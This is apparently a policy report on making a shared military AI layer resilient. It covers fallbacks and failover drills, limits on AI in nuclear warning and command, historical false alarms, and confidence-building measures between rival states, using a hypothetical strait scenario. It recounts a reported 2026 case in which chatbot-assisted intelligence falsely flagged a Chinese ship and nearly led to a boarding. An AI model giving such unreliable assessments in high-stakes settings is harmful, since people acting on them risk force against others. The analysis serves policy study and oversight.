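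A faulty update that crashes the main computer will also crash a standby that receives it at the same time. Arden should update the main computer first and the standby a few days later. The delay leaves the standby exposed for longer to any flaw that the update fixes, so an urgent security patch may justify a gap of hours instead of days.

AP reported that outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) between 11 and 17 November 2026. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA outage to work to patch flaws that AI had found.

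Rushed patching could explain why failures at separate organisations cluster without an attacker, although officials did not say that it explained the whole week. Similar clusters are likely in a crisis, when Arden's engineers hurry to patch every known vulnerability. If three systems then fail in a day, headquarters should ask what was patched the night before as well as what Belmar has done. A log of recent changes, kept on paper or on a separate computer, would let the duty officer check for recent patches in a minute or two.

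### The Army's prototype

Staff need records of who did what on the system to tell a fault from an intrusion. The US Army's early prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control system apparently lacked them. The Army's chief technology officer rated the prototype "very high risk" in a September 2025 memo. The Army could not control which users saw which data, track what they did, or confirm that the software was secure. One outside application had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

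The memo became public in October 2025. The Army said it had mitigated the problems by then, and the contractor, Anduril, called the memo an outdated snapshot. Assessments are meant to find such flaws in prototypes, so the memo is weak evidence about the system soldiers will eventually use. But the claim that the problems have been dealt with comes from the Army and its contractor, so a reviewer should ask to see the repeat test.

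The same weaknesses would also slow recovery. If Arden can't tell what an intruder changed, it can't be sure the backup copy is clean, and restoring the layer from it could restore the intruder's access too.

### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | Helps when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Second model on the same platform | A supplier leaves or the first model breaks | The platform, data or network is down |
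| Local computing on the frigate | The data centre or the link to it is lost | The frigate has the same faulty software, or needs data from elsewhere |
| Older system | The new platform fails | Engineers have removed its data feeds, or staff have forgotten how to use it |
| Manual procedures | Every computer fails | There is more work than people can do |

A second model is the cheapest choice and probably the best protection against a dispute with a supplier, like the one with Anthropic, but it doesn't help if a data centre is bombed. Local computing protects against that loss. A frigate, for example, could carry a smaller model and a copy of the map, and keep the map updated from its own radar. The copy would lack new satellite images and intercepted messages, so the screen should show when data last arrived from each outside source.

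Older systems can be valuable because they share little with the new layer. But they cost money every year, and the savings from a shared platform come partly from closing them. Arden could keep one old system for tracking ships and close the old systems for supply and administration.

Manual procedures can still be used after almost any failure, but armed forces may no longer have enough people to carry them out. In the American corps, a targeting cell of 20 people matched one that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. The corps could not return to the old method with only 20 people. Suppose six sailors on the frigate can each follow five vessels by hand. Together they can follow 30 of the 60 vessels on the radar, so the captain needs a rule written beforehand for choosing which 30.

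Whichever fallback is in use, the standing orders should say that a lost picture is not by itself a reason to fire first.

### How two models can fail together

Two models from different companies share much of their training data. They will also read the same stale record, and may receive the same badly written instructions from the platform. A document written by an enemy to mislead one model may also mislead the other.

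The failure of one model can also cause the second to fail. Suppose each can handle 600 requests a minute and normally receives 400. If one stops, the other receives all 800, so its queue grows by 200 a minute. After ten minutes, 2,000 requests are waiting, and a new one takes more than three minutes to get an answer. The captain's question about the boats may be behind a thousand office requests, such as formatting slides. The layer should therefore drop office work automatically when one model fails, and Arden should test this under full load.

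A standby also goes out of date if nobody uses it. Arden could send it a tenth of ordinary requests every day, so that staff learn how it behaves and engineers notice when a connection breaks. Each new version of the standby needs the same retesting as a new main model.

### Rehearsing the change-over

Each of Arden's first drills should remove one thing, such as a model, a data feed or the link to headquarters. Later drills can remove the whole data centre while an exercise team plays the patrol boats. The crew should know that drills happen but not when. A few senior officers must know the time, and a separate team should keep watching the real strait, because Belmar could attack during a drill.

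The testers should record how long the crew takes to notice the loss and to get a usable picture, and how many vessels are missing from that picture or shown in the wrong place. They should also ask each officer, before anyone explains the drill, what caused the blackout. If most of them answer "an attack", the crew needs better ways to diagnose a fault.

A fallback that takes 20 minutes to start is useless when boats are 15 minutes away, so the frigate's local map would have to run all the time, ready to take over in seconds. A second model for supply forecasts could take a day to start without much harm.

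A few successful drills are only weak evidence that change-overs are reliable. By the same calculation as for the vessel labels, 20 change-overs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent, and 60 with a rate of up to about 5 percent. Short weekly drills would reach 60 in a little over a year, but engineers would need to restart the count after any major change to the system.

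Arden also has to rehearse the loss of a supplier, which is slower and involves lawyers as well as engineers. Once a year, one headquarters could work for a week without its main model. Staff would learn which prompts, agents and reports work only with that model, and officials would find out whether the contract lets them keep running it.

Crews should practise switching back too. When the layer returns, its map may still show the strait as it was before the blackout, while the crew's paper log is correct. The restored map should stay marked as out of date until somebody has entered the log and checked the map against it. Arden can then reconnect one function at a time, starting with the map and ending with anything that sends orders to weapons.

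## Limiting AI in nuclear warning and command

Nobody can take back a mistaken nuclear launch, so the systems that could contribute to one need stricter limits than the rest of a shared AI layer. Before setting those limits, reviewers have to distinguish the decision to use nuclear weapons from the much larger system that informs it and carries it out.

### The decision and the system around it

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) how American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, while NC3 is the equipment, procedures and people that carry warning to leaders and orders to the forces. The Air Force alone owns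 more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could do so.

A president might have weeks to decide. Under launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, it might be only minutes.

The doctrine divides the work into five functions.

| Function | What it covers | AI in use or proposed | Limits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, supplying and maintaining nuclear forces | Predicting repairs, modelling ageing warheads, improving weapon safety | US policy says AI should not compromise weapon safeguards |
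| Planning | Writing and changing plans for nuclear use | Faster planning, partly to reduce harm to civilians | A Senate bill would ban AI from nuclear targeting |
| Situation monitoring | Detecting launches and following other forces | Semi-automated detection today; AI proposed for removing false tracks and combining sources | General promises of human control |
| Decision-making | Assessing an attack, reviewing options, consulting | Summaries and suggested options | Several states promise that people will decide |
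| Force direction | Sending orders and carrying them out | Defending the networks against intruders | US policy calls for human action to carry out the president's decision |

Published accounts differ on how much AI these functions already use. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Six months later, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, called AI "integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large streams of data, as quoted in Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon, although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued.

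These accounts may all be right, because Strategic Command does a lot of analysis outside NC3. But they don't establish which warning or planning tasks depend on a model today.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't binding and includes no way to check whether either side keeps to it. Scharre and Depp consider it a valuable first step.

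In a 2022 UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France had already committed themselves to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This promise is broader in one respect, because the word "informing" should cover warning as well as launch. The paper doesn't mention AI, as Shanahan notes. A draft of the American-led political declaration on military AI had similar wording, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

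The other five nuclear-armed states joined neither text, and their situations differ:

- Russia inherited Perimetr, a Soviet system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the leadership. Johnson mentions media reports that it now uses AI, but these are weak evidence. Most histories of the system describe a bunker crew who would still have to act.
- North Korea passed a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether "automatic" means a machine or a standing order.
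- India has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which gives it less reason to launch on warning.
- Pakistan keeps the option of using them first.
- Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it publishes no policy on controlling them.

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual US defence law, made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section names three safeguards: how weapons function, how forces confirm that an order is genuine, and the principle that carrying out the president's decision takes "positive human actions". It sets no penalties. It also encourages some uses of AI, such as securing warning networks and modelling the condition of warheads.

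A proposed stricter rule would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the 2027 defence law, finished on 10 June 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.

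On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They mentioned AI in both early warning and command, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### What the promises leave open

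These promises leave the same gap as the captain's approval of a strike, because software can shape everything the person deciding sees. Suppose Arden had nuclear weapons, and its president had eight minutes to decide and a screen showing "200 missiles, high confidence". Arden would be keeping a promise like the one Biden and Xi made even if the president couldn't check the number and didn't know that AI had produced it.

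Shanahan worries most about AI outside the nuclear system. A vision model in Project Maven might label trucks as missile launchers, and an analyst might then use a language model to summarise the week's sightings. That summary could shape a nuclear assessment whose readers don't know AI contributed. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

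*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. Disclosure wouldn't solve that problem, and a long list of the models involved could make it worse. It would probably help more to send the president fewer statements, each with its source and a note of whether a person has checked the evidence.

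### Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor

Missile warning has a safeguard that most military information lacks. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, a practice its officials call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars detect missiles by radio echo once they rise above the horizon, which can be many minutes after a launch from another continent.

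A natural event that fools either radar or heat-sensing satellites is unlikely to fool both. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. A satellite built to detect the heat of rocket exhaust would not have confirmed the alarm.

An AI filter shared by both sensors could defeat this safeguard by letting evidence from one sensor influence the other's report. Suppose officers put the odds of an attack at 1 to 10,000, and a satellite alarm is 100 times as likely during an attack as at other times. The alarm raises the odds to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 percent. The radar then finds an object that looks as much like debris as like a warhead, which should leave the odds unchanged.

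But if the radar's software has already read the satellite alarm, it may label the object "probable warhead". An officer who treats this label as new evidence, as strong as the first alarm, multiplies the odds by 100 again and gets 1 to 1. The president hears that two independent sensors agree and that there is a 50 percent chance of an attack, but the officer has only the satellite's evidence and has counted it twice. This can happen even if the two sensors share no faulty hardware, unlike in the earlier double-alarm calculation.

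A shared filter could also hide a real attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. If one such filter screened both satellite and radar data, it might discard both reports of an enemy missile unlike any in its training data.

Combining the data can still be useful, since two faint signals may together reveal something that neither shows alone. Officers should have one display for the satellite's report and another for the radar's, both as they were before any software compared them, and a third for the combined assessment.

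### Three false alarms

#### The test data of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that runs the warning system, had mistakenly let data from a simulated attack into the live computers. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no launches, and the alert ended within minutes. NORAD later moved such testing to a separate facility.

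#### The faulty chip of 1980

On 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing, and displays at different command posts didn't match. Staff called NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later. Engineers traced it to a failed computer chip, worth less than a dollar, that put false missile counts into messages to the command posts.

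#### The sunlit clouds of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the reports. The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it false. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radars never confirmed a launch.

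Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that Petrov is the kind of person people imagine when they call for a "human in the loop". But Petrov could see how many missiles the satellites had reported, he knew the system was new, and his job allowed him to doubt it. An officer who saw only "attack confirmed" would have had much less to reason from.

#### Would AI have helped?

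AI might have prevented two of the alarms. Agahi points out that software can look for unusual sensor readings that suggest faulty equipment. Erratic missile counts would be easy to detect, and a model trained on enough examples of sunlit clouds might have recognised the reflection. The simulated attack of 1979 would have been harder to identify as false, because its designers had meant it to look real. A record of where the data came from would probably have been a better safeguard than a more capable classifier.

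In both American cases, the sensors worked correctly and the error arose between the sensors and the screens, where a shared AI layer would sit. Officers caught the errors because they could still bypass the computers and check with the sensor sites. But these are only three cases, and all ended well, so they can't show how often such checks would succeed during a war.

### When conventional and nuclear missions share systems

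Nuclear and conventional forces often use the same satellites, networks or data, which specialists call entanglement. The American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also track conventional missiles, and they helped warn American troops in Iraq of Iran's missile strike in January 2020. An enemy might therefore attack these satellites to win a conventional war, but American leaders could see their loss as the first step of a nuclear strike.

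The nuclear policy scholar James Acton argued in 2018 that this kind of misreading could lead to nuclear war even if neither side wanted one. That year, the US government warned in its nuclear policy review that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning or command systems.

Striking Belmar's coastal radar would be even more dangerous if Belmar had nuclear weapons and the radar also fed its nuclear warning system. Belmar's leaders couldn't tell whether Arden had struck the radar to protect its frigate or to blind them before a nuclear attack.

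A shared AI layer can create the same problem even when front-line forces share no hardware. If one data centre processes both frigate movements and nuclear warning data, a strike on it disrupts both. A hacker who breaks in to read ship positions may appear to be preparing to disable nuclear forces. The risk could grow. Kimball also reports that in October 2024 the head of Strategic Command praised AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

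Conventional surveillance can also affect nuclear stability. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find a state's submarines and mobile launchers, that state would be less sure it could retaliate after an attack and more tempted to strike first. Arden might want such a system only to protect its supply ships, but Belmar's admirals would see it tracking the submarines they rely on for retaliation.

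Sharing satellites is less expensive than building separate ones, and a network with more users may be harder to destroy. An enemy may also hesitate to attack a satellite that carries nuclear warning, but only if the enemy knows what the satellite does and still cares during a war.

### Which uses are worth the risk

Supporters of limited AI use have a strong case for using it in work far removed from a crisis. Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific research. Maintenance forecasting belongs in the same group if technicians inspect a part before replacing it, because a wrong forecast would then waste some labour but would not need correcting within minutes.

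Cyber defence is also valuable, because an intruder in the warning network could cause a false alarm or block a real one. However, software that disconnects suspicious links could cut off a radar when it is most needed. Arden could let the software isolate office computers automatically but require a person to approve disconnecting any warning channel.

The value of faster detection is harder to judge. Agahi argues that analysts may be unable to keep up with the growing volume of satellite and radar data, and that AI could help them rule out false alarms. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine these kinds of data and find connections that people miss. If this technology saved Arden's president three minutes, the president could use them to call the radar sites. But Agahi also cautions that judging whether a launch is a threat, unlike detecting it, depends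 on political context that AI may lack.

Kimball argues for much wider limits. He says that AI in nuclear operations will probably increase miscalculation, because speed can weaken human oversight of the plans as well as the decision. Shanahan expects the risks of much shorter decision times or less human involvement to outweigh the benefits. Neither side of the debate has data from a nuclear crisis. Because an error could kill millions of people, it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to add AI.

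A few scholars have considered automating retaliation. According to Johnson, the rationale is that if a machine is certain to strike back, an enemy has less reason to test whether a frightened leader would. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, likewise argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But with such a machine, a false alarm like the one in 1979 could have started a war, with no officer to telephone the radar sites. In a 2023 article, Johnson reported a consensus among nuclear powers that the danger of an accidental nuclear exchange outweighs any benefit.

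For Arden, this suggests allowing AI in maintenance, research and supervised cyber defence, but in detection only if the two kinds of sensor stay separate. Language models should not assess whether an attack is under way or recommend a nuclear response, since small changes in a test can greatly change their advice.

### What separation would require and how to inspect it

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states need to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The table outlines what such safeguards could look like within one country.

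| Requirement | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|
| Satellite and radar reports reach officers through separate software and servers | Trace the connections, then feed a false launch into a copy of one system and see whether the other reacts |
| Officers can see the original readings and call the sensor sites | Turn off the AI displays in an exercise and time how long officers take to get the readings |
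| The conventional AI layer can't write to the warning system | Try to send data back through every link between them |
| Simulated attacks can't enter the live system | Try to load marked test data into an offline copy of the live system |
| Every assessment names any AI that contributed | Choose past assessments at random and trace each statement to its source |
| AI output can't change alert levels or prepare weapons | Search the software for such commands and check who approved each past change |

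The third requirement still lets conventional forces receive missile warnings. Engineers can use a one-way link, with a transmitter on the warning side, a receiver on the other and no return cable. A fault or intruder in Arden's shared layer couldn't reach the warning system through that link. Leaders would still need ordinary intelligence about Belmar's politics and troop movements, which should reach them in a separate, labelled report.

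Inspectors should never feed simulated launches into the live system, because a mistake could cause another false alarm like the one in 1979. They should test a copy instead, but they also need to compare its software versions and wiring with those of the live system, because the two may differ.

Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. It warns that earlier reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that testers can validate them adequately. Those assumptions may no longer hold once AI is involved. Between reviews, any change to software that handles warning data should require a new check.

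The inspectors would need security clearances, technical skill and independence from the command that runs the system. They should also be able to pause a faulty AI function.

Foreign inspectors would find it much harder to verify limits on AI in nuclear warning systems than limits on missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show which model filters a radar signal. A state is unlikely to show a rival its warning software, since the rival could look for ways to keep it from detecting an attack. Even if it did, its engineers could install a different version soon after the inspectors left.

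## Reducing misreading between adversaries

Belmar's officers have to guess what Arden's leaders intend from the ships, radar signals and radio traffic they can observe, because they can't see Arden's dependency map, test results or holding points. A change that makes Arden's decisions safer can therefore look threatening to Belmar.

Suppose Arden's missile crews used to take 20 minutes to get ready, and automatic alerts have cut this to two. Arden's captain gains time to think. But its adversary Belmar, which used to get 20 minutes' warning of an attack by watching the crews prepare, would now get only two. Belmar also can't tell a routine alert from the start of an attack.

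Secrecy makes this worse because Belmar's planners have to guess whether a person approves every Arden strike. They could lose their fleet if they wrongly assume that a person does, but they would only take unnecessary precautions if they wrongly assume that Arden's software can fire by itself. Cautious planners will tend to assume the worst, and their precautions will then alarm Arden.

Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* argues that AI could make signals between states harder to send and to read. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy most needed to know how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which he could not learn from a count of its missiles. Similarly, when a fleet raises its alert level, its adversary wants to know what the fleet's leaders meant by it, but they may not have meant anything if software raised the level automatically.

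### A mistaken report about a Chinese ship

In 2026 an AI-assisted error nearly led to a confrontation between the United States and China. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept and board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying parts related to nuclear weapons. The report was wrong, and an analyst had prepared it with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which summarises a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and that officials found the error shortly before the operation. A Chinese commentator, retelling the incident in Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026),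 writes that aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it unsound.

All three accounts rely on CNN, so they count as one source. They also do not establish how much the chatbot and the analyst each contributed to the mistake. If CNN's sources are right, this is a better example of near-miscalculation between states than the school at Minab, because a factual error almost led one major power to use force against another's ship.

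If the boarding had gone ahead, China's leaders would have seen American special forces on a Chinese ship, but not the chatbot's mistake behind the operation. An American explanation that blamed AI might have sounded like an excuse, and even if they had believed it, it might not have calmed them. Just Security describes research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of errors by AI-directed systems than of human errors such as an accidental shootdown, partly because they want to punish a rival for delegating lethal decisions to a machine.

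Fujimoto and Benz cite a related argument by the policy researcher Chris Meserole. States usually settle a misunderstanding by presenting evidence until they agree on what happened. If a state can't explain why its model failed, or promise that it won't fail again, its rival has less reason to accept its account of the incident.

### A morning in which both sides act defensively

Suppose Arden and Belmar both have shared layers and neither wants to fight. Belmar starts a naval exercise, and this happens:

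| Time | Action | Purpose | How the other side reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Arden switches its layer to the crisis setting, so weapons crews get alerts immediately | To avoid a surprise attack | Arden is getting ready to strike |
| 09:20 | Belmar moves its missile launchers out of their depot | To avoid losing them all at once | Belmar is getting ready to fire |
| 09:35 | Arden sends an uncrewed boat to watch the launchers, and a navigation error takes it into Belmar's waters | To find out what Belmar is doing | Arden is marking targets |
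| 09:45 | Belmar jams the boat's radio link, which also disrupts the frigate's | To stop the boat without sinking it | Belmar is blinding the frigate before an attack |
| 09:50 | The captain asks to strike the jammer | To restore the link | |

Each step is a reasonable response to what the side taking it can see. Arden's records are also mostly accurate, so better labels would not have prevented the escalation.

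Arden's rules require 30 minutes between a plan for a coastal strike and its approval, so no strike can happen before 10:20, which gives both governments time to talk. The rule would have helped much more if Belmar had known about it at 09:00, because its commanders could have left the launchers in their depot and watched for other signs of an attack. But they would have needed to believe that Arden would keep to the rule in a war.

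A message would help most at 09:35. Arden could report that an unarmed boat was off course and ask Belmar to escort it out. Belmar would have no reason to trust the words alone, since an attacker could send the same message. Arden could therefore stop the boat's engine and switch on its lights. Belmar could see these changes for itself, and they would make the boat less useful for spying.

If both navies had agreed beforehand that either could jam a stray uncrewed boat within a set distance, the captain at 09:45 would have recognised the jamming as the usual response.

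Arden's layer could also reduce the misreading. It has a record of what Arden did that morning, so it could show the captain that Belmar's launchers moved 20 minutes after Arden's own alert. The captain could then see that Belmar might be reacting defensively, though the timing wouldn't prove it. If the layer tracked only Belmar, every move Belmar made would look unprovoked.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

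The US and Chinese governments both talk about keeping people in control of AI, but they differ on international rules. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi had made a similar point in Washington in September. According to China's account of those talks, he proposed continuing an AI dialogue and jointly preventing misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

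At the September summit, China and the US agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and their militaries are to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told ABC that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. The two official statements on the AI channel, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence".

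The statements are also very short. Neither defines an incident, names the people who will answer, or sets out what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also summarises Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. Huxiu's commentator, giving a personal reading rather than an official position, expects the main dispute to be over who decides what counts as a serious threat, because Beijing wants equal treatment and doesn't want Washington to set the threshold alone.

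The commentator also notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks on the American side. This could matter in practice because an officer who discovers that a chatbot has misidentified a Chinese ship would need to know whether to use the AI channel or the military one, and the published texts don't make that clear. Huxiu's commentator suggests that the ship incident prompted the AI channel, since CNN's report came out two days before a round of talks in New York. Neither government has made that connection, and the timing is weak evidence for it.

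Giving the American account after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote nine days later that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement as Bessent described it also wouldn't have prevented the boarding of the Chinese ship, because people were involved at every stage of that plan but were relying on a false report.

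Unofficial contacts can go into more detail. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, points to a long-running dialogue on AI and security between Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington. Participants in such talks can test ideas without committing their governments to them, but they have no authority to bind their navies.

### Declared limits

Arden could announce, without revealing any code, that its software can't start a strike on Belmar's coast and that a person must wait 30 minutes before approving one. But Belmar couldn't verify these limits in peacetime and would learn of a breach only when missiles arrived. Arden would also be tempted to keep a secret, faster setting for a war it feared losing.

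A state's declaration is more believable if keeping it serves that state's interests. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals might each insist that the other keep people in control, even people they don't trust, because they would trust a fully autonomous force even less. Arden's government also has reason to want the 30-minute delay, because it protects Arden from acting on its own errors.

Some declarations would add to the danger. Just Security warns that states could threaten automatic attacks on anyone who enters their airspace or contested waters. Such a threat might deter deliberate intrusions, but carrying it out against the stray boat at 09:35 would start a battle.

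### Incident hotlines

A government can use a hotline to tell its adversary that something has gone wrong, which may also reveal a little about the system involved. Both sides can make test calls to check that the line works, but neither can verify that the other's message is true, and an attacker might send a false one to buy time. A government might also stay silent because the failure is embarrassing.

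The most common problem with a hotline may be that nobody uses it. India didn't use its military hotline after its missile flew into Pakistan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) has a title that is sensible advice for Arden too. Duty officers who speak every week about routine matters are more likely to pick up the phone in an emergency.

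Arden and Belmar could also agree on a short form for the first message. It might give the time and place, whether weapons are involved, what the sender is doing to stop the problem, and how the other side can check. An officer could send it within minutes, long before engineers know the cause.

### Notice of exercises

Advance notice reduces the number of alerts that Belmar has to interpret. If Arden raises its readiness 20 times a year and announces 18 of these as exercises, Belmar has only two left to interpret. Arden should also give notice when it tests a faster alert setting or a large change to the layer, since these can look like mobilisation. The notice would have to leave out details that would help an intruder.

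Belmar can partly verify a notice by comparing the announced dates, places and ships with what its radar shows, but it can't verify that an exercise won't turn into an attack. Russia described its build-up around Ukraine before the 2022 invasion as exercises. States can also stay just under a reporting threshold. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, a state must invite observers to exercises with at least 13,000 troops. Russia said its 2017 Zapad exercise involved 12,700, and several Western governments believed the real number was much higher.

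Notice of an exercise is therefore more useful for preventing false alarms than for detecting a planned attack. Belmar should keep its own warning sensors running during an announced exercise, and Arden shouldn't treat this as hostile.

### Agreed conduct for uncrewed systems

Rules of conduct have worked before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which barred their ships from simulating attacks on each other and set up regular meetings to discuss complaints. Arden and Belmar could add rules for uncrewed boats, such as a minimum distance from crewed ships, a visible signal when the control link fails, and a limit on what each side may do to the other's stray boats.

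These rules are the most promising measure for the strait because they reveal little about the software and are the easiest to verify. They cover what a boat does rather than how its software selects actions, and both sides can record a boat's distance and speed with radar and cameras.

A state might still send a boat too close on purpose and blame a malfunction. It would risk no crew, and an AI failure is hard to disprove. The agreement should therefore hold the owner responsible whatever the cause. If Arden's boats break the distance rule five times in a month, Arden should have to keep them farther away until it fixes the problem, and Belmar shouldn't have to prove intent.

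### Shared test methods and reports of failures

Rivals can share test methods without sharing results. For example, they could agree on how to measure false alarms under jamming, and each could then run the test in private. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Each side would benefit if the other's software raised fewer false alarms.

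Sharing even a test method indicates which failures a military worries about. If the two sides also exchanged scores, neither could be sure that the other had tested the model it uses. A state could submit a more cautious model, or train its model on the test.

Reports of failures are more useful and more sensitive. If Arden reported which paint scheme fools its model, Belmar could use that paint scheme. Arden could instead report only the effect, such as that its software had wrongly classified a civilian vessel as hostile on a certain date, and leave out the cause until engineers had fixed it. Belmar could check reports of incidents it had seen itself, but would never know how many other incidents Arden had left out.

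Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also encourages Beijing to keep its reports vague. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same things about the United States.

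### Who has joined the wider agreements

Several broader texts cover military AI. None is a treaty, so a state that ignores one breaks no new legal obligation, but the existing laws of war still apply.

| Text | Support | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| American political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by October 2024, without China or Russia | Training, testing and safeguards against unintended behaviour |
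| REAIM summit in The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 states | A general call for responsible military AI |
| REAIM summit in Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 states, including the United States but not China | Principles on law, human control and accountability |
| REAIM summit in A Coruña, 2026 | 45 states, without the United States or China | Practical steps, including crisis communication |
| UN committee resolution, 2024 | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining | Encouragement to address opportunities and risks |
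| UN committee resolution, 2025 | 166 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | The same, with a three-day meeting in 2026 |

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits for governments, companies and researchers. Of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit, 35 initially signed its declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that this is the first REAIM outcome document that neither the United States nor China supported, and doubts whether there will be another summit.

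REAIM (2026) comes closer than its predecessors to addressing the situation in the strait. It names miscalculation and escalation among the risks of military AI. It invites states to share their policies and methods of assessing risk, hold joint tabletop exercises, and consider visits to each other's facilities and arrangements for crisis communication. But all these measures are voluntary, and it asks states to share information only where they judge that doing so is consistent with national security.

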